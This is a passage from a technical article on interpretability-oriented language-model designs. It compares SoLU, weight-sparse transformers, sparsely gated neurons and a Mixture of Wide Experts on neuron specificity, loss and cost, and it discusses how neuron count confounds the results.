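| Dense | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.523 | 0.384 |

Rotation barely changed the scores of the dense model and the standard mixture of experts, as the symmetry argument predicts for the MLP output. It clearly lowered the score of the new design, whose coordinates were about as specific as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model (0.489). Choosing a few experts isn't enough to produce clean output coordinates, since the standard mixture of experts also chooses a few. As with SoLU, though, the ratings cover only strong activations. They also come from one trained model of each kind and don't cover the hidden neurons inside the experts.

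The new model predicted text slightly better than a dense model that used about as much computation per token, with a loss of 2.417 against 2.452. The standard mixture of experts did much better, at 2.22, with 3% more computation and a third more parameters. Keeping the experts' outputs separate therefore seems to make the model's predictions worse.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What singles out the axes | Evidence of cleaner units | Cost | Largest model |
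|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Exponentials of single neurons | Interpretable neurons rise from about 35% to 60%, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model | Like a 30–50% smaller model without the extra normalisation; almost none with it, but features may be hidden | 50 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Limit on nonzero weights | Circuits with about 16 times fewer edges; no share of interpretable neurons | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
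| Sparsely gated linear neurons | Scoring and selection of single neurons | Related tokens use similar groups; no ratings of single neurons | Many more parameters for the same computation | 4 billion parameters; interpretability tested only in a four-layer model |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | One output coordinate per expert | Specificity of 0.523, against 0.384 after rotation | Higher loss than a standard mixture of experts | 274 million parameters |

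The studies measured different things, so the table can't show which designs have cleaner neurons. SoLU is the only design whose individual MLP neurons were rated in a large model, and its advantage was smallest there.

Models with sparsely gated neurons have far more neurons than dense models that use the same computation. Schug's 4-billion-parameter model, for example, has over ten times as many neurons per layer as Llama-3.1-8B. This complicates what seems to be the best evidence against a trade-off, the improved perplexity of these models, because superposition also predicts less mixing when neurons are plentiful. The weight-sparse models fit this pattern, since making them wider without adding nonzero weights improved both their predictions and their circuits. To separate the effect of the design from that of the extra neurons, researchers would have to compare models with equal numbers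 of neurons and similar performance, and rate each neuron over its full range of activations.
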